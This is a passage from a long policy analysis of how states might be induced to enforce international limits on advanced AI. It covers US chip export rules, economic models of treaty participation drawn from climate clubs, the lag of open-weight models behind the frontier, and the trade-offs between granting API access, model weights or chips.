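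A draft letter from August 2026 would have told 35 signatories not to join China's rival framework. The draft doesn't prove that any government received the letter, so it is better evidence of what officials were considering than of what they required. The demand would also differ from asking for help with enforcement, because a country can stop smuggled chips while taking part in a Chinese programme. If Washington made access depend on staying out of Chinese institutions, it would be rewarding countries for taking its side, even though a regime to limit advanced AI would eventually need China as a member.

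### China's offer, the Paris call and the Shenzhen meeting

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and said that China would share its experience and products with other countries, particularly in the Global South. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone can download without promising to police the chip trade. That makes the models attractive to a government that resents American conditions, though they are less useful to one that wants a large data centre full of advanced chips.

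The Paris call of November 2026 asks for commitments but states no way to enforce them. A government that signs it and does nothing won't lose chips or access to models. This probably makes the call easier to sign, and it avoids the complaint that powerful suppliers are dictating terms. But it gives a reluctant government no new reason to pay for inspectors or turn away a profitable customer.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same month. The main result on AI was the unwritten understanding, reported by Bessent, about keeping humans involved in military decisions. It does not limit the training of frontier models or require either government to enforce a limit on a third country. The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most to a restraint regime, have so far accepted no enforcement duty towards each other.

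### How far this resembles a shared obligation

American chip policy has most of the parts that section two's proposals require: a benefit the supplier can withhold, a duty that includes enforcement against others, and an agency that judges whether a country has done enough. A country's status can rise, as the Emirates' did, and could fall under the November rule. Governments can evidently start attaching such conditions without a treaty.

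But the countries subject to the conditions did not agree to them, either with one another or with the United States. BIS decides what counts as effective enforcement, applies the test and chooses the penalty. Malaysia can comment on the rule during the 60-day comment period, as any company can, but it has no vote on the terms. BIS also did not promise that a country with good export controls will get its chips. In the ten-state example, the members wanted the shipment blocked because that would make each of them safer. Malaysia may not share Washington's view of the danger, in which case it would be enforcing the controls in order to get chips.

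The rule is also designed to deny computing power to certain countries, however it is used. A Chinese company that rents the equivalent of 800 H100s for harmless scientific work can trigger the licence requirement, because the only use BIS exempts is recommending products and content to customers. An American company could train a far more dangerous model in the same building without triggering it. A restraint regime would instead have to base its limits on the project's size or danger, wherever the developer came from.

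The United States does bear some of the cost. Its chip companies lose sales, and BIS has to pay for licensing staff and investigators. But Washington imposed these burdens on itself and can reduce them when it likes. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to send certain chips to China and Macau. Ten months later, Washington adopted case-by-case review for Malaysia and the other four countries. A Malaysian minister could reasonably ask why his country should turn away Chinese customers when Washington is willing to consider allowing some chip sales to China.

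That question would be harder to ask if the United States had accepted a limit too. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, it would have to stop large training runs at home and admit monitors to its data centres. The chip rule and the Emirates' arrangement require neither. Under both, American companies may train models of any size, and no other government can withhold anything from the United States for failing to enforce the rules.

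Some of these controls could still help enforce limits on advanced AI. The customer checks that BIS now expects of data centres would help find prohibited training runs, whoever was paying for them. Customs officers who learn to trace chips going to China could also trace chips going elsewhere. But the governments that control the chip supply would first have to agree on a limit that applied to their own companies, and then let the countries enforcing it help decide what counts as enough enforcement.

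## How large the benefit must be for states to do their share

When one government asks another to pay for customs inspectors in return for access to AI, the second government's finance ministry will want to know what the access is worth and what would happen if the inspectors did a poor job. Economists have a simple way to set out this choice, and they have studied it closely for climate agreements, which face a similar free-rider problem.

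### The participation condition

Whether a member does its duty depends on four quantities:

- V is the yearly value of access to the member, after paying for it, compared with the best substitute it could get elsewhere.
- c is the yearly cost of doing the duty.
- b is the member's own gain from the restraint that its effort buys. In the example of the chip shipment, this was the 30 that the exporter gained from blocking the sale.
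- q is the chance that the other members discover a year of shirking and punish it by withholding that year's access.

A member that does its duty gets V + b − c. One that shirks saves c and gives up b, and it keeps its access only if it escapes punishment, so on average it gets (1 − q)V. Doing the duty is at least as good as shirking when

V + b − c ≥ (1 − q)V

which simplifies to

qV + b ≥ c.

The participation condition is that a member's expected penalty for not doing its share of enforcement, plus its own gain from doing it, must at least equal the cost of doing it. The safety that other members' enforcement provides does not count, because the member enjoys it either way. A regime could therefore be worth trillions to the world and still give a member's customs service no reason to inspect shipments.

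In an invented example, a country has a V of $3 billion, a b of $0.1 billion and a c of $1.2 billion. The expected penalty must be at least c − b, or $1.1 billion, so q must be at least 1.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.37. If a better free model then reduced V to $1 billion, even certain punishment would cost the country less than the $1.1 billion it saves by shirking, so it would choose to lose access rather than do its share.

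| Value of access, V ($ billion a year) | Lowest q that makes the duty worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 1 | None |

Higher fees have the same effect as better substitutes. If the provider charged this country another $2 billion a year, V would also fall from 3 to 1. A country that is already paying as much as it is willing to pay would lose little if the provider cut off its access, so threatening to do so would have little effect.

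q depends on both detection and punishment. If inspectors discover 60% of defaults but the members agree to punish only half of those, q is 0.3 and the country in the example shirks. If they punished two-thirds, q would rise to 0.4 and the country would do its duty. Duties that are hard to check, such as searching for hidden data centres, will have a low q.

A longer ban can make up for poor detection. Suppose V is 3 but q is only 0.2. A banned country loses 3 in the first year but only 1.9 in each later year, because it then also avoids the 1.1 burden of the duty. Over a three-year ban, it would lose 3 + 1.9 + 1.9 = 6.8. A one-in-five chance of that is an expected loss of 1.36, which is more than the 1.1 saved by shirking for a year. But no ban is long enough to deter shirking when V is 1, because the country is better off outside.

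Real governments don't weigh costs and benefits this neatly. The cost may fall on a customs agency and a few exporters while hospitals and software companies get the benefit, and a minister may care more about the exporters. The condition still shows which numbers the scheme's designer would need.

### Whether the supplier would carry out the threat

Cutting off a member also hurts the supplier. Its companies lose customers, and the member may stop cooperating on other matters, such as military bases or intelligence. The supplier will carry out the threat only if doing so is better for it than tolerating the member's failure to do its share.

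Suppose, again with invented figures, that cutting off a member would cost the supplier $0.6 billion in fees and $0.2 billion in lost cooperation. The enforcement that the member neglected is already lost, so the supplier has to weigh this $0.8 billion loss against the cost of future defaults. If each further default costs it $0.3 billion and letting this one pass would lead to two more, leniency costs $0.6 billion, and the supplier will probably be lenient. If it expects three more, leniency costs $0.9 billion and the threat to cut the member off becomes credible. A supplier might therefore punish the first default in a large group, where many others are watching, but ignore the same default by a valuable ally whose example others are unlikely to follow.

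Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe. A supplier could make its threat more believable by withholding only its newest models, because it would lose less by doing so. But if that cut the penalty in the first example from 3 to 1.5, the members would need to discover and punish 73% of defaults instead of 37%.

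Punishing one member can also hurt others. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, members could suspend a country's right to trade emission permits if it broke its limit. Barrett notes that suspending a large seller would have raised permit prices for every country that needed to buy permits, so those countries might have refused to support the suspension. Members of an AI regime could have the same difficulty if the defaulter hosted data centres that they all used.

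He contrasts this with a trade dispute in which the punisher had strong reasons to act. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might matter. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

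### Clubs, selective incentives and punishing the lenient

The idea of a members-only benefit goes back to the 1960s. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), James Buchanan asked how many people should share goods that lie between the purely private and the purely public, such as a swimming pool. For a purely private good, the answer is one person or one family. A pool can serve more, until the added crowding outweighs what another subscription saves the existing members.

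API access can get crowded, like a swimming pool. But swimmers pay for a pool that only they use, whereas members of a restraint regime would contribute partly by enforcing limits that also protect outsiders. The regime may therefore benefit from having more members than the supplier of access would choose to serve.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that members of a large group will not usually act in their common interest unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward for contributing. He called such rewards and penalties selective incentives. In a large group, each member's own gain, b, is usually tiny compared with c, so qV has to cover nearly the whole cost to meet the participation condition. A state whose b exceeds c, as a great power's might, needs no such reward.

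In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer simulation in which players could cheat. Players who saw someone cheat could punish the cheater, but doing so lowered their own score. Strategies that scored well became more common in later generations. Cooperation did not reliably take hold, because players who left the punishing to others scored better. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which players also punished anyone who saw cheating and did not punish it. This could sustain cooperation if enough players were willing to punish at the start.

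A metanorm for AI would require members to penalise a supplier that kept serving a defaulter. This would be hard to do if they relied on the same supplier. For example, nine governments whose hospitals run on American models would find it hard to punish the United States for continuing to serve a tenth government that had defaulted.

### Why agreements without an outside penalty stay small

No court can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models agreements that each state stays in only as long as it wants to. In both of the paper's models, agreements could achieve little when many countries shared a resource.

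The UN's food and agriculture agency, the FAO, published a worked example of his approach with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is 10A − 0.125a², where A is the total pollution the ten countries cut and a is the amount the country cuts itself.

A country acting alone gains 10 from each unit it cuts. Each further unit costs more than the last, so it stops at 40 units, where the next would cost more than 10. If three countries act together, they count the gain to all three, so each cuts 120 units. Each member then gets 4,600, compared with 3,800 without an agreement. But the seven countries outside the agreement get 6,200 each, because they benefit from the members' cuts while still cutting only 40 units each. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out.

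The agreement therefore stops at three members. Together the ten countries get 57,200, compared with 38,000 without an agreement and 200,000 if all of them cooperated. The FAO reports that under some other assumptions about costs and benefits, many countries sign. But when the total number of countries is large, this happens only if cooperating would gain them very little.

When a country leaves, the remaining members penalize it by cutting less pollution. The threat is credible because cutting less is then in their own interest. But one departure barely changes how much a large group wants to cut, so the penalty is small. An AI restraint regime that responded to shirking only by enforcing a little less would have the same weakness, and the reduced enforcement would make every member less safe.

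### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a club of countries that would use trade, an issue separate from climate, to penalize non-members. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price, the cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, at or above an agreed minimum. Members would also charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

Nordhaus tested the idea with a model that divides the world into 15 regions and uses 2011 data on output, emissions and trade. Each region joins if joining maximises its own economic welfare, counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoids and the effect of the tariffs. He assumed that regions would not pay one another to join and that outsiders would not retaliate.

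He tried 44 combinations of four minimum carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100) and eleven tariffs, from 0% to 10%. In each case the computer started with a set of members and let random groups of regions join or leave if the change benefited them. It stopped when it could find no group that would benefit from a change. Membership stabilized in 38 of the 44 cases.

No region joined without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. At carbon prices of $12.50 or $25, tariffs of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more achieved over 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. Nordhaus also ran the model with no tariff, starting from a coalition of the countries that had originally accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and the coalition dissolved every time.

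His example of the United States fits the participation condition well. If the other rich countries have joined at $25 a ton, joining costs the United States an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts and saves it $3.4 billion in climate damage, a net loss of $8.2 billion without tariffs. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade as an outsider and gain $36.7 billion as a member. That makes V $52.3 billion, b $3.4 billion and c $11.6 billion, so joining leaves the country $44.1 billion better off. The value of q is not in doubt, because everyone can see who has joined.

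The tariffs failed at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the penalty for staying out does not. The penalty also shrinks when fewer regions join, since an outsider pays tariffs only to members. In an AI regime, c could similarly outgrow V, because better training methods would raise c whether or not V rose.

### Retaliation and other criticism

The most common criticism is that outsiders would retaliate. Barrett had already warned in 2008 that using broad trade restrictions to enforce an agreement that others consider unfair could start a trade war. To prevent this, Nordhaus proposed "climate amendments" to trade law that would allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation against them.

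The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, objects that this would be very hard. Every WTO member would have to agree to amend the organization's most-favoured-nation rule, which generally stops a country from treating some trading partners worse than others. The countries facing the tariffs could therefore veto the amendment.

Nordhaus has a partial reply. In his model, every region preferred a club with penalties and a modest carbon price to no penalties at all. Even regions that stayed out preferred it, because they gained more from the members' emission cuts than they lost to the tariffs. So even they might have a reason to vote for the amendment. But he assumed that nobody retaliated when he calculated those gains, so they cannot show that the club would survive a trade war.

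Retaliation is probably most dangerous when a club is new. A club of two countries could face tariffs from every other country, while a lone outsider would have little power over a club that included most of the world economy. The sanctions might therefore work well once a club is large but fail to get one formed.

The penalties might also need to be much larger than Nordhaus thought. Bourany (2024) calculated that the best climate club would have a carbon price of $110 and a 50% tariff on outsiders' goods. It would leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, because lowering the carbon price enough to attract them would not be worth it. Leaving out the most reluctant countries would be riskier with AI, because a single excluded country might train a dangerous model.

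Barrett warned that strong penalties can also lead negotiators to weaken the duties so that nobody incurs the penalties. A government that feared losing its AI services might insist on a promise to "cooperate" instead of a deadline for investigating smuggled chips.

Nordhaus offered the model as an extended example and said that a climate club should go ahead only if its benefits justified the danger to world trade.

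### From tariffs to access to AI

The biggest difference between a tariff and the loss of AI access is how large the penalty can be. Members can raise a 2% tariff to 4% if it is too weak, but a supplier can't increase the penalty once it has withdrawn all its models. Its customer loses only the difference in value between those models and the best substitute. This loss, V, depends on rival companies and published model weights as well as on the regime, so a designer would have to measure it.

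Moderate tariffs can also benefit the country that imposes them, because foreign exporters have to lower their prices. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* uses this effect by setting penalties at the level that transfers the most from free riders to club members. Withholding AI access, by contrast, usually loses the supplier money, and it may send the customer to a rival that uses the extra income to improve its models. Nordhaus's results are therefore weak evidence of whether a supplier would carry out its threat.

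Nordhaus assumed that regions which joined would adopt the agreed carbon price, and the tariff in his model falls on countries that openly stay out. A member of an AI regime could accept the access and neglect its inspections, so the regime would have to catch members that only pretend to do their share.

One way to make the penalty larger is to bring in the suppliers of substitutes. If the United States and China both withheld their best models from a defaulter, it would lose much more than if only one did, though it could still run any weights it had already downloaded. Another way is to add trade restrictions, as Trager and colleagues proposed. If V is 1 in the first example and a tariff costs the defaulter another 1, q needs to be only 0.55. But trade restrictions would bring back the danger of retaliation.

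Paying members an AI dividend might work better in some respects. Money has no free substitute, the regime can choose how much to pay, and the supplier saves money by withholding it. In the same example, adding a dividend of $1.5 billion to access worth $1 billion would reduce the q needed to 0.44. But someone would have to fund the dividend every year that members did their duty, and the income from advanced AI would have to be large enough.

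Dividing the money could also break up the regime, which is why Nordhaus excluded payments between countries. If three countries share 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. A carbon price avoids this because the negotiators only have to agree on one number. Members of an AI regime could try something similar by fixing a formula for everyone's share before they know how much money there will be, and by making it hard for a majority to change the formula.

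## Checking whether AI benefits can be withheld

Threatening to withdraw AI access can influence a government only if it cannot get something similar elsewhere. A regime could easily stop paying cash to a member that defaulted, but it could not take back a published mathematical proof. Access to the best current models falls between these cases because it can be withdrawn, but free models usually catch up within months.

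### Benefits from easiest to hardest to withhold

The order in this table is a rough judgement, since some benefits are easy to cut off but also easy to replace.

| Benefit | Who could withhold it | What leaks | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash dividends | The fund that pays them | Nothing, though a rival government could pay instead | As fast as a rival decides to pay |
| Advanced chips | The few governments that control the supply chain | Smuggled and resold chips | Slowly, but chips already delivered work for years |
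| Rented compute | The data centre's owner or its government | Computing time rented under another name or from another owner | Quickly, if somebody has spare chips |
| Current frontier models | The developer or its government | Similar abilities in rival models | About three to eight months |
| Patented drugs | The patent holder and governments that enforce the patent | Copies made where nobody enforces it | As long as a factory needs to copy the drug |
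| Security fixes | The software's maker, until release | The fix itself | At once on release |
| Older models | The developer, if it never published the weights | Published models that are as good | Already leaked, in most cases |
| Proofs and other published science | Nobody | Everything | At once |

Cash ranks first among the benefits that could be withheld, because a defaulter cannot copy or smuggle a payment it never received. No fund exists yet to make these payments, and the companies that earn income from AI would first have to pay some of that income into one.

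New chips are hard to replace because the five places Belfield named carry out different steps in making them, so a refusal by one can hold up the others. Withholding models works only if every developer of a good enough model refuses. International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* describes scarce computing power as perhaps the biggest long-term obstacle for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It also reports that DeepSeek is preparing a major shift to Chinese-made chips, so withholding chips for long enough may help create a substitute for them.

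A data centre can cut off a tenant in minutes, and the tenant keeps no hardware. The weak point is identifying the tenant, since a banned customer can rent through a front company.

A drug patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, but it has to describe the drug, so a government outside the regime could let its own factories make copies. Withholding medicines would also harm patients for the failings of a customs service.

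### How far open-weight models lag

The main substitute for a closed frontier model is an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the world's leading model was not clearly better.

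Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results to decide whether one model was clearly better than another. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag would grow to six months if their scores had to be strictly higher. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. Both would make the true gap larger.

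*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts for open-weight models, and a host may serve a degraded version.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts open-weight models' lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier.

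AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on, and they lack the active defenders a real company might have. It also did not try especially hard to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The results cannot be extended to other abilities, or to the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

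Later work suggests that those jumps were hard to match. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performed well below the newest frontier models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

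The American centre, CAISI, found a wider gap in general ability. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, points out that CAISI includes a private test of its own, and that both CAISI and Epoch run models in simple set-ups rather than in the coding tools that developers train them to use.

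The newest general estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on 3 December 2026 using a single index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it had grown daily since then because no better open-weight model had come out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a government that refuses to use Chinese models faces a lag almost twice as long. Raschka compared public releases, and developers may have reached these scores earlier in private.

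It is reasonable to plan for free models lagging the frontier by three to eight months. With a five-month lag, a state that loses access stays five months behind for as long as the frontier keeps moving, so the penalty does not wear off after five months. But a restraint regime is supposed to slow the frontier. If its members stopped training stronger models and everyone else carried on at the same pace, free models would catch up in about five months, and the threat to withhold access would then give the regime almost no leverage. To keep its leverage, the regime would have to stop others from publishing models as good as its own, or offer something else.

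### How capability spreads

Published weights are the most direct way to get AI that others want to withhold. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that governments could run Kimi K3 on their own systems, where no foreign provider can switch it off. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, then released them.

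Developers can also imitate a strong model without having its weights. In distillation, they send the model many questions and train their own model on its answers. Distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. Distillation also creates a problem for any regime that rewards members with online access, because each new customer could collect answers for training another model.

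Falling prices reduce the value of access even when the cheaper model is worse. International Business Times reports prices of about $3.48 per million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $25 for Anthropic's top model. A country that used 10 trillion tokens a year would pay about $35 million for DeepSeek's model and $250 million for Anthropic's. Losing Anthropic's model would hurt that country only if the model were worth at least $215 million a year more to it than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, cut their prices again in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

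The same report describes new open-weight models from two American companies, Nvidia and Reflection. The Chinese company Moonshot and the French company Mistral both published model weights in the same week in November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. A regime that wanted to keep good models from a defaulter would therefore need American, Chinese and French developers to stop publishing them.

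Governments have shown little sign of requiring this. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal that would make companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad but would approve open-source technology automatically. China is also promoting its own framework for AI cooperation, and free models help to attract members. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly leave out open-source models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

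These substitutes are now good enough to use for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

A four-month lag in access to AI would matter little to a ministry that uses it to translate forms, but it could decide whether an agency that defends computer networks finds a flaw before an attacker does. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla may also have put more people on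 the job, so the model may not account for the whole increase. Still, a government would almost certainly see value in doing the same for its tax office or power grid five months before others could.

AISI calls this lead "preparation time" for defenders. It is most useful when the closed model can find flaws that no published model can, but the evidence that it can is mixed. The AI company Vals tested models on simulated company networks. OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners may use, completed 81% of the tasks, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report. But Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading models when British and American testers asked it to develop exploits. Free models may be nearly as good at routine attacks and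 defences but well behind on the hardest ones. They can still help in an emergency. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web.

A short lead in research can bring a lasting advantage. Most patent systems give the right to whoever files first, so a company that finds a drug four months before its rivals can control sales for years. A country whose laboratories always worked with models a few months out of date might often lose patents to foreign rivals. It would also lose scientists to countries where they could use better models.

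Running a model for a whole country also takes chips, even if the weights are free. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of about seven Nvidia H100 chips. A government could therefore run at least one copy on a cluster smaller than the 16 H100s at which Scher and colleagues propose to start monitoring. One copy might serve an office, but a national health service would need many more copies.

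Chips may also be hard to find. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A state that lost both online access and chip imports would get much less out of free weights than one that lost only online access. Withholding chips is only partly effective, however, because smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

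### What excluded states receive anyway

Some benefits of AI reach a state whether or not it has access to the models. If AI lowers the cost of designing a car, buyers abroad may pay less for the car. If AI helps write a proof or identify the cause of a disease, foreign scientists can read about the result. These benefits cannot motivate a government to do its share of enforcement, because it gets them either way.

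Nordhaus, who later proposed the climate club, estimated how much of the value of innovation ends up in this category. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he used data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and found that innovators captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. They kept about 7% at first, and competition then reduced their extra profits by roughly a fifth each year. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices.

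If AI followed the same pattern, developers would keep about $2.2 billion from innovations worth $100 billion. An AI dividend that took half of that would have $1.1 billion to distribute, while about $98 billion would go directly to customers. Controlling the developers' profits would therefore give a regime control over very little of AI's value to the world.

The estimate covers one country's economy before modern AI, and a few companies that controlled all the best models might keep more than 2.2% of the gains. Nordhaus also measured how innovators and consumers divide the gains, not how countries do. A poor country that imports few of the goods that AI makes cheaper may gain little. A country without access to the models also can't use them to make things for itself, such as better software for its clinics in its own languages.

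A regime could try to withhold some of these wider benefits, but doing so would often harm its own members. Blocking exports of cheaper cars, for example, would hurt the members that make them. Security fixes are even less suitable to withhold. In an earlier collaboration with Anthropic, Mozilla sent fixes for flaws that Claude had found to hundreds of millions of Firefox users. Keeping such a fix from an excluded country would leave its computers open to criminals, who could then use them to attack members. Releasing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it on computers that have not been updated. A regime could give its members a few days' warning, but would have to share the fix soon afterwards.

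### Three questions to ask about any benefit

A designer can compare benefits by asking three questions.

1. **How much more is it worth than the best substitute?** Officials could try both models on the same work without knowing which is which, and then subtract the difference in price. If the answer is less than the government would save by neglecting its duty, the threat fails even if detection is certain.
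2. **How many months will it take for a substitute to match it?** If the regime needs six months to confirm a default and the lead lasts four, withholding a particular model comes too late. Withholding access to each new model as it appears can still work.
3. **How many independent suppliers must all refuse?** If one government can give orders to five companies, they count as one supplier. If anyone has already published the weights of an equally good model, no number of refusals will help.

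A ban on supplying a defaulter is less likely to hold when there are more suppliers, because any one of them can break it. If each supplier has a 90% chance of refusing, the ban holds 90% of the time with one supplier, 73% with three, and 43% with eight. This assumes that each decides independently. In practice, the last supplier yet to refuse may find it hardest to do so, because it could charge the defaulter almost anything.

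An online model for translating government forms fails the first question because free models can already translate them. A restricted model that finds software flaws might pass, at least for an agency with important systems to protect, but other models could catch up within months, so the regime would have to keep supplying newer models.

Chips are a better benefit to withhold from a country that wants large data centres. They hold their value for years, and a few governments control most of the supply. The main doubt is whether China will make enough good chips to sell abroad. If it does, it would also have to refuse to sell them to that country. Cash does well on the first two questions, but a rich rival could replace the lost payments.

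## Choosing what to grant: online access, model weights or chips

A supplier can let a partner country use a model over the internet, run the model inside the partner's borders, hand over the weights, or sell the partner chips to train and run its own models. The more of the system the partner holds, the harder it is for the supplier to take the benefit away. But a partner that holds nothing depends entirely on the supplier, and in 2026 the United States gave its allies two reasons to worry about that dependence.

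### How much control the supplier keeps

| What the partner gets | How fast the supplier can withdraw it | What the partner keeps | What the supplier can see | What someone has to guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Minutes to hours | Past answers and anything built with them | The partner's requests | Weights at the supplier's own sites, and customer accounts |
| Weights in the partner's country, under the supplier's control | Hours, if the locks hold | The building and perhaps the chips | How much the partner uses the model | Weights on foreign soil |
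| A full copy of the weights | Never | The model | Nothing | A copy in every recipient state |
| Chips without checks | Never, though it can refuse to sell more | The chips, for years | Nothing after delivery | Shipments and data centres, against theft and resale |
| Chips with location checks | Never, though it can refuse to sell more | The chips, for years | Where the chips are | The secret key inside each chip |
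| Chips that report their use and need a renewed licence | One licence period | Chips that no longer run | How many chips work together | The key that signs the licences |

A partner with API access keeps the answers it has already received, and may have used them to train its own model. It also has to show the supplier its requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company kept customers' data from that model for 30 days to study attempts at misuse, and this hurt its relationships with customers. A government that asks a model to look for loopholes in its tax system reveals them to a foreign company. The same records could also help a regime, for example by showing that a member was passing its access on to an excluded state.

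API access is also the easiest form to secure, because the weights stay at sites the supplier has chosen, whereas each additional country hosting a copy would give thieves another place to try. Even the supplier's own choice of sites may not be safe. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

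The supplier could install the weights in a data centre in the partner's country without giving the partner a usable copy. The weights would stay encrypted in storage, and the chips would decrypt them in protected memory only after the supplier had sent a key. If the supplier stopped sending keys, the model would stop when the last one expired. The partner's requests would never have to leave the country, which would appeal to a ministry that handles secret information. But the partner's government controls the building, and in a dispute it could lock out the supplier's staff and have its own engineers try to extract the weights. The security of the arrangement therefore depends on how well the chips can resist a state that has physical access to them.

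A full transfer of model weights is quick and permanent. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would take about seven minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The recipient could then retrain the model to remove its safeguards without the supplier seeing it. The supplier would keep some leverage as long as models kept improving, because it would still control the next one. But if the regime succeeded in stopping frontier models from improving, the transferred copy would stay as good as anything the supplier had left to withhold.

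A location check can reveal whether a chip has been moved from where it was delivered. A server sends the chip a coded question that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The check fails if someone extracts the key, and it cannot show what the chip is doing.

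To control how its chips are used, a chipmaker could build them to record how many are working on one job, or to stop unless the supplier sends a new licence every month. With monthly licences, the supplier could cut off a recipient within a month of it breaking the agreement. But a criminal who blocked the licences could shut down a hospital's computers. A government that had spent billions on a data centre might also refuse to buy chips that a foreign power could switch off.

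### The June 2026 suspension

API access had its first serious test in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

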